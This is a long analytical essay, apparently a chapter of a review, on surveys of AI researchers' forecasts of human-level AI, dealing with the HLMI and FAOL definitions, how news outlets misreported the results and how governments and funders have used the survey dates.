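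The chapter's argument then fails under its own definition. If one event is harder than the other, researchers should give different dates for them, so the 69-year gap isn't a framing effect. The gap is evidence that researchers' answers are unstable only under the definition the ESPAI actually used.

The swap also makes researchers look more cautious than they were. If they gave even odds to machines doing every task by 2047, they should expect machines to be able to do most professions sooner. An official who used the chapter to plan for the automation of most professions would be using the date for a harder event. The review's working definition of AGI, systems that can do "most economically valuable work", is close to Müller and Bostrom's, so the mistake would affect the timing of AGI as the review defines it.

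The review's summary defines HLMI correctly, so the error is probably a slip. According to the review, language models drafted most of its prose, and its human authors had to correct drafts that "conflated distinct concepts". Nobody outside the project can tell whether a model or a person introduced this mistake. It would also be easy to miss when checking references, because the cited paper does report a gap of about 70 years.

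HLMI has at least one more meaning. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the term as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work.

| Who used the term | What machines must do | How well | Cheaper than people? | Median or headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most human professions | As well as a typical human | Not required | 2040–2050 |
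| ESPAI, 2023 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task | Better than humans | Not mentioned | 2030 |

A writer who reports that "forecasts of HLMI" range from 2030 to 2050 is therefore combining answers to three different questions from three different groups. The first two dates are also misleadingly similar. Researchers in 2023 gave a much harder event roughly the same date that an earlier group had given an easier one, which suggests that opinion had changed.

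People also misread FAOL, as in the review's claim, mentioned earlier, that it requires economic deployment. One possible source of confusion is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers' page of results, which includes "Think feasibility, not adoption" under HLMI but quotes only the end of the FAOL definition, without that instruction. Even the shortened version includes the words "could be built", so a careful reader could still avoid the mistake.

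### The case for quoting HLMI alone

More people answer the HLMI question than the FAOL question, over twice as many in 2023. This is a weak reason to leave FAOL out, because both groups are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between the two dates. But it does show that the organisers consider HLMI the main question. Most of the graphs and comparisons between groups in their 2017 paper are also about HLMI, so citing the paper only for HLMI doesn't distort its priorities.

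HLMI is also closer to what most readers want to know. According to the 2017 supplement, the organisers chose its definition to capture "human-level AI" or "general AI". FAOL sounds like a forecast about employment, and readers who see it unexplained may well imagine a world in which nobody has a job.

Quoting the HLMI date also allows comparison with other surveys. In a 2017 survey, Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts a question almost identical to the ESPAI's HLMI question. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2061 for Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, against 2057 for their own machine-learning researchers. (The 2057 differs from the 2061 headline date for the first ESPAI wave, apparently because it is a median of individual answers.) They take the close match as a sign that their result holds beyond machine learning. The comparison works less well with Müller and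 Bostrom's survey, whose question also uses the term HLMI but asks about professions, as FAOL does.

The boldest defence is to dismiss the FAOL date, as Mowshowitz does after giving his readers both dates. This is fair, because readers who disagree have the information they need to object. He also calls even 2047 "high but in the reasonable range", so he prefers the date nearer his own expectations.

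Mowshowitz's essay shows why the choice matters. Researchers in 2023 were divided over whether slower AI progress would be better, and he finds this understandable in people who don't expect HLMI until 2047. If he believed that date, he writes, he wouldn't be looking to slow AI down in the next few years either. He calls it a "crux" for him whether AGI is at least 25 years away. Such an argument depends on the date, and 2116 would make the case for waiting much stronger than 2047 does.

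### The case against

The supplement that explains the purpose of HLMI also undermines the case for quoting it alone. It lists "three sets of questions eliciting HLMI predictions by different framings", which ask about HLMI directly, about the automation of all occupations (FAOL), and about recent progress in the respondent's own area. So the organisers originally included FAOL as another way to measure the same thing, and quoting only the HLMI date hides how much the two answers differ.

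A defender could answer that the third method came much closer to HLMI than to FAOL in 2023, so two of the three methods agree. But the third method covers only single areas of AI, so this agreement is at most weak support for the HLMI date.

Even if HLMI is the better measure, readers need the FAOL date to judge how much to trust it. On its own, 2047 looks like the middle of a settled range of expert opinion, but the same profession gave an FAOL date of 2116 in the same month. In the worked example earlier, a reader who started at nine years moved to 13 after hearing only the HLMI date and to 23 after hearing both, so a writer who omits FAOL makes a ten-year difference to that reader's estimate without saying so.

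The error also always makes human-level AI look nearer, because the omitted date, FAOL, has come out later than HLMI in every wave. If writers varied which date they dropped, readers who followed the subject for years would at least see both.

This is true of the dates but not of how they change between surveys. From the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, so a writer who reports only HLMI makes the shift look smaller. Between 2016 and 2022, HLMI barely moved while FAOL became 28 years later, so a report on HLMI alone would hide that researchers had become more doubtful on the other question. AI Impacts avoids the problem in its public summary of the 2023 results by writing that the expected time to human-level performance fell by "1-5 decades".

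### When sceptics choose

A sceptic can instead quote only the later date. "AI researchers don't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2116" accurately reports the 2023 wave, though it is as misleading as quoting 2047 alone. The sceptic can argue that the preparatory questions make the FAOL group think harder, but those questions may also bias the answers towards later dates.

Writers have still more freedom because they can also choose which probability to quote. They can cite the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 to alarm readers, or the 50% chance of FAOL by 2116 to calm them. These dates are 89 years apart and appear in the same abstract. The 10% dates for the two events, 2027 and 2037, are much closer together than the 50% dates, mostly because they are nearer to the time of the survey. At both probabilities, FAOL was between three and four times as far away as HLMI.

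Always quoting the HLMI date, whatever it is, is better than picking whichever date suits the argument, and it protects the writer against the charge of cherry-picking. But the reader still gets the same one-sided picture, whether or not the writer intended it.

### A fair sentence

Adamczewski wants writers to stop reducing the survey to one year. His shortest suggested wording for the 2023 results is that AI experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". A range is better than a single date because it shows readers that the forecast is uncertain, though on his figures there is a 40% chance that the event falls outside it. But he gets the range by combining HLMI and FAOL, so readers can't tell that the answers depend on which question the organisers asked. A longer version describes the event as "all tasks or occupations", which readers may also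 take for a single question.

It is better to keep the two dates separate and name the word that distinguishes them. A sentence that quotes either date should also say when the survey was conducted, because results can appear long after researchers answered, and make clear that the forecast is about what machines will be able to do, not what employers will use them for. "Predict" is too strong a verb for these answers. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers to "just give us your current best guesses".

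A writer with room for a second sentence should use it to explain that the two questions describe nearly the same event and that nobody knows why the answers differ so much. With room for only one, this would do:

In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI venues guessed when machines would have an even chance of being able to do all human work better and more cheaply. Their answer was 2042 when they were asked about tasks and 2098 when they were asked about occupations.

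## How have news media reported the surveys?

Grace and colleagues report that Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, ranked the paper on the first ESPAI 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017. The BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist and The Economist all covered it. Few people who heard about the survey this way will have read the paper, so their idea of what researchers think depends on what reporters chose to include.

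### An even chance becomes a prediction

Grace and colleagues posted the paper online on 24 May 2017. Eleven days later, the British radio station LBC (2017) reported on its website that AI would be able to beat humans at everything "in less than 50 years". The respondents had given this only a 50% chance of happening within 45 years. LBC's post also joked that Arnold Schwarzenegger was coming to terminate people's jobs, so few readers are likely to have taken it for a careful summary.

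Weller and Gould's more sober report for Business Insider, *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), doesn't mention the 50% either. It tells readers not to expect a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027. Even if trucks could drive themselves by then, many firms would still own older ones that need drivers. Under the definition of HLMI, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces, respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Weller and Gould also give 2051 instead of 2061 as the year for all tasks, and the World Economic Forum republished the article with that mistake.

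The confident tone of the news reports was already in the paper's abstract, which states that "researchers predict AI will outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years" and gives a single year for each, such as 2024 for translation and 2027 for driving a truck. The abstract mentions a 50% chance only for all tasks and all jobs, though the years for individual activities also marked a 50% chance. Even a reporter who copied it faithfully would therefore have misled readers about trucks. Government Technology, a magazine about technology in the public sector, followed the abstract's pattern.

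Axios' *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans* (2017) included the 50% probability attached to the forecasts for both tasks and jobs. It also reported the gap between Asian and North American respondents' forecasts. But it added, as if the study had found this, that AI would then "rapidly become superior to humans". The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

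Another report, Sandle's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything*, misidentified the respondents by describing the survey as a poll of researchers at Oxford and Yale. Those universities employed some of the people who ran the survey, but the respondents could work anywhere. The headline leaves out the 50% chance attached to the prediction, but the article's first sentence gives it.

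### A share of people and a probability

When the second wave came out, Grace (2022) listed the date for HLMI first among the results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The figure that became famous came from a question about risk. Half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

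That result contains two percentages, a share of people and a probability, and makes sense only with both. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, gave both in a presentation the next year, though he spoke only of extinction. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, then omitted the 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% also believes that AI could cause extinction, so the headline understates how many researchers think it possible and makes their belief sound stronger than it was.

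Semafor's report on the 2023 wave, *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, has the probability in its headline but not the share of researchers who gave it. The article says that a majority thought there was a 5% chance, but the survey found that a majority gave *at least* 5%. One respondent in ten gave 25% or more, which a reader would not guess from "a 5% chance".

In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace warns against a third mistake, reading "median 5%" as "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes". If 1,000 researchers answer and the median is 5%, at least 500 of them give a chance of 5% or more, but the mistaken reading implies that only about 50 expect such outcomes. This error makes the result look much less alarming than it is, so misreporting doesn't always exaggerate researchers' concern.

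Some critics of the coverage made mistakes of their own. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a copy of an article from the site Warp News, points out that only 162 of the 738 respondents had answered the question Harris cited. It divides 162 by the 4,271 people invited and calls the result a 4% response rate. But each question goes to only part of the sample, and people who never saw this one can't have refused to answer it. The small number does make the share less precise. If *p* is the share and *n* the number of answers, the usual margin of error is

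1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 81 out of 162 people, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure for all such researchers could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. AI Impacts adds that everyone who finishes the survey gets two questions about outcomes like extinction, so the result doesn't depend on these 162 people alone.

The article rightly objects to how the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the survey in the New York Times. He wrote of "over 700 top academics", but that is roughly the number who answered any part of the survey.

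### Scientific American's objections

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on the 5% chance of extinction. When the magazine asked AI researchers about the survey itself, several said they disliked it.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, had been invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He objected that some of them tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. A researcher who gives HLMI a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, would answer such a question with 5% but put the overall risk from HLMI at 1%. A headline with "5%" would exaggerate that overall risk fivefold. But most of the ESPAI's questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and their medians in 2023 were no lower.

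Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because its questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply to her invitation. She suspects that people with less e-mail, who tend to be more junior, are more likely to reply. She may be right, but respondents' forecasts did not differ significantly with their years in the field. She also complains, with more reason, that the organisers don't invite people through the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well answer questions about risk differently.

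Dietterich's most serious point is that respondents don't analyse the risk carefully and don't have to give reasons. The same is true of their predicted dates for human-level AI, which the article never mentions. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a reason to collect their opinions, but not to treat them as evidence about the risk.

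The article also reports that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humans extinct. The funding is a good reason to check the questions for bias, but it doesn't show that they are biased. Like the coverage the article criticises, Scientific American's headline is too strong. It states as fact that the survey exaggerates, while the line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased".

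Other reports from the same month were better than the headlines described above suggest. VentureBeat gave the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL, included the condition that science continues undisrupted, and ended with the organisers' warning that respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. It first attributed the estimate of "at least a 10% chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment to respondents in general, but further down correctly attributed it to roughly half of them. Gizmodo wrongly dated the survey to December instead of October, but conveyed the spread of opinion by writing "The overwhelming feeling? Uncertainty."

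### One survey, released twice

In October 2025 a journal published the paper on the 2023 wave, and PYMNTS, a news site about payments and finance, reported that researchers had "this month" released the largest survey of AI experts to date. The answers were two years old. The PYMNTS article doesn't give the date of the survey, though the journal abstract by Grace and colleagues opens with the words "In October 2023". AI Impacts had collected a newer set of answers ten months before the article but had not yet published it. Readers of PYMNTS would have thought that 2047 was researchers' latest estimate for human-level AI, but the estimate from the newer answers was 2042.

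The claim about the survey's size was also out of date. Grace and colleagues called the survey "the largest survey of its kind" in their January 2024 preprint, before O'Donovan and colleagues collected answers from 4,260 researchers. Tech Brew had covered that larger survey six months before the PYMNTS article, and noted that the survey's question about AGI didn't ask for a date.

PYMNTS also left out the survey's condition that science continues undisrupted. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that a war or another disaster will stop HLMI from arriving by 2047 should lower the 50% for that year to 40%, but can't make this adjustment without knowing that the survey excluded disasters.

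PYMNTS reported the 2116 date for full automation of labor, but explained it as "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". The survey's questions about full automation of labor and high-level machine intelligence both ask about feasibility, so PYMNTS presented an unexplained conflict between the answers as a finding about society.

Academic publishing makes it easier to mistake old survey results for new ones. A survey can appear first as a preprint and again in a journal, and each release looks like news. When Axios called the first ESPAI "new" in December 2017, the preprint had been online for almost seven months and the answers were from 2016. Organisers also have reasons to care about novelty. In June 2017 Grace apologised for the delay in sharing results, explaining that the team had tried not to spoil their "newsworthiness" for academic publishers.

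### Autumn 2026: the fourth wave and a poll by Cybernews

Portfolio covered the December 2024 wave on 4 October 2026, soon after AI Impacts published it. The article gives the survey and publication dates, the response rate and the age of the data, and explains that the sample doesn't represent the whole AI industry. One heading calls the results "a warning, not a prophecy". However, the teaser on Portfolio's site says that "half of AI researchers" put the risk of extinction or loss of power at 10% or more, although the figure covers only those who answered.

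The small Cybernews poll mentioned earlier surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Over half (52.4%) thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

| | ESPAI, December 2024 | Cybernews, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Authors at six leading venues in 2023 | People who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints |
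| Answers analysed | 1,580 | 103 |
| Invitations | 19,874 | Not reported by Playtech |
| Event | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person |
| Form of answer | Years and probabilities | One choice from a list of periods |

The 22.3% is 23 people. If the 103 participants were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight points, giving a range of 14% to 30%. But Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews found the participants or how many people declined, so readers can't tell from its account whether the sample is biased. The question also doesn't let participants express uncertainty. A researcher who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within five years and a 60% chance of taking longer has to pick one period, and the poll records that choice as if it were a firm belief.

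A poll that a publication runs for its own story has the advantage of speed. Cybernews's results appeared within weeks, while the ESPAI's took 21 months. Cybernews's poll also covered issues that became pressing only recently, such as whether AI can already improve itself with little human help (26.2% said yes).

A publisher can find a headline in almost any set of answers. In one poll, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% want slower development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that "more than half" favour slowing or stopping. Both reports fit the figures, which add up to 54.9%, though "stopping" is stronger than a temporary pause. The margin of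 error is nearly ten points, so another sample of the same size could easily have put the total below half.

The poll also doesn't show that researchers have turned against fast progress since the last ESPAI, because the two surveys asked different questions. Cybernews asked what the industry should do. The ESPAI asked which speed of progress would make respondents most optimistic, and Portfolio reports that 34% chose a slower speed, 29% the current speed and 34% a faster one.

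Playtech warns readers that the poll doesn't represent a consensus among scientists. Live Science was less careful with the AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current methods would produce AGI. Its headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, implies a general agreement, although the other 24% didn't express this doubt and many researchers didn't take part. The article itself accurately says "most of the researchers polled".

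### What accuracy costs a reporter

A date is easier to report than a probability curve, because readers can work out how old they will be in 2042 or whether they will have paid off a mortgage, and a reporter with 400 words can't explain how the survey organisers combine the answers. Without a survey, the reporter would probably call a few well-known researchers instead. In *Katja Grace*, a TIME profile by Pillay (2024), Grace says she thinks people would be more wrong about researchers' views if there were no surveys, because "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" give a different picture.

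But most of the errors above would take only a few words to fix, and the missing words were usually in the paper.

| Error | Example | Words that would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers presented as new | PYMNTS | "in October 2023" |
| Even chance reported as a prediction | LBC | "there is an even chance that" |
| Condition dropped | PYMNTS | "if science continues undisrupted" |
| Spread left out | Semafor | "though one in ten said 25% or more" |
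| Respondents presented as the whole field | Live Science | "most of those who answered" |
| Share given without the probability | BroBible | "at least a 10% chance" |

Pillay's profile qualifies the survey results in only a few words. Pillay opens by saying that researchers' views "vary widely", and introduces the forecast for 2027 with "if science keeps progressing smoothly". The profile's one overstatement is that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", when 70% had said it should be prioritized more than it is.

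Editors may worry that so many qualifications will make readers distrust the numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of which was on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. When a report gave a range around a figure, readers saw the figure as less certain but trusted it and its source only slightly less. The experiments used statistics about things that had been measured, such as unemployment. Readers might lose more trust in a forecast whose two versions differ by 56 years, but some loss would be reasonable in that case.

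## How do governments and international bodies use them?

The ESPAI's organisers have presented it as useful to governments from the start. "To adapt public policy, we need to better anticipate these advances", Grace and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2017 paper. But officials who cite surveys of researchers don't necessarily treat the dates as deadlines. A White House report of 2016 quotes such a date as a reason to keep asking researchers, and a British government paper of 2023 quotes several as evidence that experts disagree. Two documents are too few to establish what governments do in general, but they show which caveats officials kept when they cited the surveys.

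### A reason to keep asking

The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was written by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council took its date for human-level AI from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The report says that half of the respondents thought human-level AI was "at least 50 percent likely to be achieved by the year 2040".

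The council keeps the most important caveat, that the predictions are "highly uncertain", and a footnote cites a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It still considers surveys useful "when they are repeated frequently enough to measure changes in judgment over time", which comes close to treating them as a record of opinion. However, the council writes of "human-level General AI", though the survey asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The council also doesn't mention that the answers were three or four years old.

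The report's cover letter is harder to square with the survey. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly in the next 20 years, which means by 2036. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 can hardly agree. If the chance is the same every year from 2016 on, a 50% chance by 2040 implies

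1 − 2^(−20/24) ≈ 44%

by 2036. The chance could be concentrated in the later years, but for 2036 to be "very unlikely", at 10% say, the remaining 40 points would have to fall in the last four. The letter gives no source for its judgement. It may reflect what researchers told officials at the workshops held for the report, where they saw "no clear path toward General AI". Either way, the White House was more patient than the survey it cited.

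Although the council didn't think human-level AI was close, it wanted a government committee to watch for milestones in AI and report to senior officials, and it wanted companies to warn the government when a milestone was near. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, calls the outcome "very promising" and quotes a recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. These recommendations hardly depended on the survey's date, because monitoring and research make sense whether human-level AI is 20 years away or 60.

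The council also warned that outsiders would find progress harder to follow if competition made companies more secretive. This problem now affects the ESPAI, because researchers at frontier companies have since published less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents.

### Evidence that experts disagree

The Government Office for Science prepared the British paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, in the months before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy". It reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 give "a 50% likelihood of human level AI by 2040-2068".

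GO-Science opens the paragraph containing this range by stating that AGI "is not inevitable", then gives estimates from experts it consulted itself, which ran from 2025 to 2070 to never. It cites the survey dates to show that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so they support neither hurry nor delay.

GO-Science warns that surveys use different questions and definitions, and that some have small samples, poor designs or self-selected respondents. But these warnings are in paragraph 21 of its paper and the dates are in paragraph 33, so a civil servant who searches for a date could easily miss the warnings.

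The range also understates the disagreement it is meant to show. It covers only the combined results of surveys, which are much closer together than the answers of individual respondents. It leaves out the FAOL dates too. GO-Science lists the 2016 ESPAI among its sources, and that wave put FAOL in 2136, nearly 70 years after the end of the range.

GO-Science last updated the page in April 2025, more than a year after the 2023 wave's results appeared, but its range still draws on no survey later than 2022. The omission matters little in this case, because the 2023 wave's HLMI date of 2047 falls inside the range.

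GO-Science cites the surveys but makes little use of them. It argues that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because the danger from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it. A system could be far better than people at writing malicious software and still not count as AGI. For planning, GO-Science instead offers five scenarios for 2030, which differ in factors such as who controls the best models and how the public feels about them.

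Scenarios have their own biases. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts it spoke to thought governments would need to intervene. That is reasonable for testing policies, but it means the scenarios can't show how likely a good outcome is. The ESPAI's respondents were free to be optimistic, and in 2023 most thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. GO-Science also acknowledges that it produced the scenarios quickly for the summit and may have missed some evidence.

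### A range with no arrival date

The governments at that summit also asked for an international review of the evidence on AI. More than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations helped with its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report's sections on capabilities by 2030, loss of control and jobs give no arrival date from a survey of researchers. The section on jobs does cover a question very close to the ESPAI's, explaining that economists disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

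The authors instead give a range of paths, "from incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration". The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the authors find that supplies of chips, energy and data would probably allow this to continue until 2030. They also extrapolate METR's time horizon, which stood at about 30 minutes for 80% success and had doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would reach several days by 2030.

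Next they ask what could change the trends. Progress might slow if investors lose patience or good training data runs out, or it might accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, turned these possibilities into four scenarios, each with a parallel from the history of technology.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
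|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks of several hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work with a computer and the web | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long digital tasks | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive work, while robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

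The first and last rows are the ends of the published range. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't assign them probabilities, because they see "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

They do use some expert forecasts, but mostly of narrower events. For example, they report a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts on AI forecasting put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. This question suits the section much better than the ESPAI's question does, but if this is the pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute mentioned earlier, the panel was very small.

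Could the ESPAI have supplied the missing probabilities? It could have given a rough minimum for the fastest scenario. Machines that can do every task can certainly do all cognitive work, so

P(progress accelerates by 2030) ≥ P(HLMI by 2030)

In the 2023 wave, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031, which puts the minimum at a little under 20%. The FAOL forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037, so the same argument gives a minimum below 10%. A minister might well want to know that researchers' answers implied nearly a one-in-five chance of the most dramatic scenario. But a careful writer would also have had to give the FAOL figure and explain why it differs, and a short section for policymakers may not have room for that.

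The section leaves out survey dates but still has the usual problems of forecasts. Its summary gives a figure of 125 times as much computing power for training runs by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000 times. Both figures assume fivefold yearly growth, the first over three years and the second over five. The projection for software tasks also went out of date quickly. The authors expected AI to manage tasks of several hours by 2027, but METR measured 3.1 hours at the same success rate in May 2026, three months after publication.

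### What a policymaker needs to know

Most decisions don't turn on the year in which an event becomes more likely than not. Suppose a measure costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if HLMI arrives. It is worth having once the chance *p* of HLMI in the period it covers satisfies

*p* > *C* / *L*

Officials should therefore use the 50% date only for a measure that costs half as much as the loss it prevents. If the measure costs a tenth as much, they should use the 10% date. Towns build flood walls long before a flood is more likely than not, because a wall costs much less than the damage a flood would do to the town centre.

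The 10% dates also change less between surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the 10% date for HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027 between the 2022 and 2023 waves, while the 50% date moved by 13 years. As with the gap between HLMI and FAOL, the shift is smaller mainly because the dates are nearer, but an official scheduling a programme cares about the number of years.

Officials can make a 10% chance sound negligible when they put it into words. GO-Science prints the scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which 10% to 20% is "highly unlikely" and 40% to 50% is a "realistic possibility". The 2023 wave's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is "highly unlikely" on this scale. Few ministers would spend money to guard against a risk described that way, even if the measure cost a hundredth of the loss it might prevent. The White House letter's "very unlikely" is worse, because it comes without a number.

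### A measure that takes eight years to build

Imagine a government that wants an inspection agency for advanced AI, with trained staff, secure laboratories and legal powers, and expects to need eight years to build it. The latest safe start is eight years before the date that the government plans by. With the dates of the 2023 wave, this gives:

| Planning date | HLMI: date | HLMI: latest start | FAOL: date | FAOL: latest start |
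|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2027 | 2019 | 2037 | 2029 |
| 50% chance | 2047 | 2039 | 2116 | 2108 |

An official who read these results at the end of 2023 could conclude either that the work was four years overdue or that it could wait another 85 years.

Despite the first conclusion, an agency started at once would probably have been ready in time. It would have been finished at the end of 2031, and the combined forecast gives HLMI about a 20% chance of arriving by then. The early 10% date is a reason to set up something quicker and cruder for the years before 2031, not to give up on the agency.

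Suppose the government plans by the 50% date for HLMI and starts work on the agency in 2039. The agency is then ready in 2047, instead of in 2031 with an immediate start. The chance that HLMI has arrived rises from 20% to 50% between those years, so the delay adds 30 percentage points to the chance that HLMI arrives before the agency is ready. The chance of FAOL is forecast to be below 10% in 2031 and still below 20% in 2047, so the same delay adds roughly 10 points to the chance that FAOL arrives before the agency is ready.

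If waiting saves *S*, and having no agency when the machines arrive costs *L*, the government should start at once when

P(arrival between 2031 and 2047) × *L* > *S*

Starting now is the better choice if the loss is more than about three times what waiting saves on the HLMI forecast, or about ten times on the FAOL forecast. The two wordings therefore lead to different decisions only if the loss is between about three and ten times the saving. A government that fears a loss a hundred times the saving should start now whichever forecast it believes, and one that fears a loss only twice the saving should wait. For many decisions, the 69 years between the two headline dates make no difference.

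It is easy to set *S* too low. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, points out that early regulation can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions never pursued. It also warns that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending. In the formula, a large enough *L* always outweighs *S*, so an official who uses it has to defend the size of the loss as well as the probability.

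The example also assumes that the danger comes with HLMI, but many measures address dangers that would come sooner. GO-Science and the RAND review both argue that AI could do serious harm without being generally intelligent, for instance in cyberattacks. An agency meant to prevent those attacks can't base its deadline on HLMI or FAOL, because AI doesn't need to match humans at every task or job to break into a power company's network.

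### The case for and against citing a survey

A published survey lets readers check where a date comes from. Anyone can look up the ESPAI's questions, response rate and invitation rule, and object to them. GO-Science's own consultation is harder to judge. It drew on more than 50 experts, but GO-Science chose them and, in a note in the paper, does not claim that they were representative.

Surveys also draw on far more people than any company's leadership. GO-Science warns that many of the experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that companies need to look powerful to attract investors. Published researchers have interests too, but thousands of them, spread across universities and companies, are less likely to share the same one. Officials who ignore the surveys may end up relying on the latest statements from chief executives.

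Officials will assume some date in any case. The RAND review describes 2024 exercises in which participants played out a crisis over AGI. Their recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. If an assumption about timing has this much influence, it is better to write it down and cite a source than to leave it unstated.

The first objection to using these surveys in policy is that the answers can be years old. The White House used answers that were three or four years old. In early 2026, the RAND review called 2047 the result of the most recent large survey, though the answers were more than two years old and AI Impacts already had newer ones. If a measure takes eight years to build, a delay of more than two years is over a quarter of that time.

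A predicted year also looks more exact than it is. The RAND review rates the robustness of specific predicted dates as "Low" and that of the general shift towards earlier dates as "High". The second rating may be generous, since the forecasters behind that shift read one another's work. The review advises governments to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Officials can follow this advice and still cite the ESPAI if they give more than one date and use the dates to test a plan rather than to set its schedule.

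Even if the date were current and exact, officials still wouldn't know how their policies might affect it. As the RAND review notes, an official can know that an event has a 20% chance of happening without knowing whether a particular policy would change that chance. The ESPAI asks when machines will be able to do everything, not when they would be able to if governments limited computing power or paid for more safety research. Its organisers could ask about such cases, and the answers might be more useful to a government than another headline date.

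The RAND review also suggests tying some decisions to events that officials can observe, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks. The National Science and Technology Council had a similar idea in 2016, when it collected possible signs that general AI was approaching. One was a robot that could do all the housework, and another was a method that could apply what it learned from one kind of task to many others. By 2023, GO-Science was describing the second as the ordinary way to build AI products. An official watching for that sign would have had reason to reconsider the 2016 judgment of "very unlikely" without waiting for another survey.

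But a sign is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If AI starts finishing month-long projects two years before HLMI, a government still has time to tighten a reporting rule, but an agency that takes eight years to build, if started then, would be ready six years after HLMI arrived. Officials can wait for a sign before taking quick measures, but they have to start slow ones based on forecasts, and the slowest measures require looking furthest ahead, where researchers' dates are least reliable.

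## What part have the surveys played in choosing causes and funding AI safety?

Cause prioritization means comparing problems, such as malaria and risks from AI, before choosing projects within them. Funders and career advisers who do this usually ask how much harm a problem could cause, how much others are already doing about it, and how much good extra money or work would do.

The date of human-level AI matters to funders because it determines how soon they have to spend money and which projects can finish in time. For example, a student who starts a six-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2032. She will have ten years to use what she learned if machines can do all human work by 2042, but she can work until retirement if that doesn't happen until 2098.

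### A survey for a book

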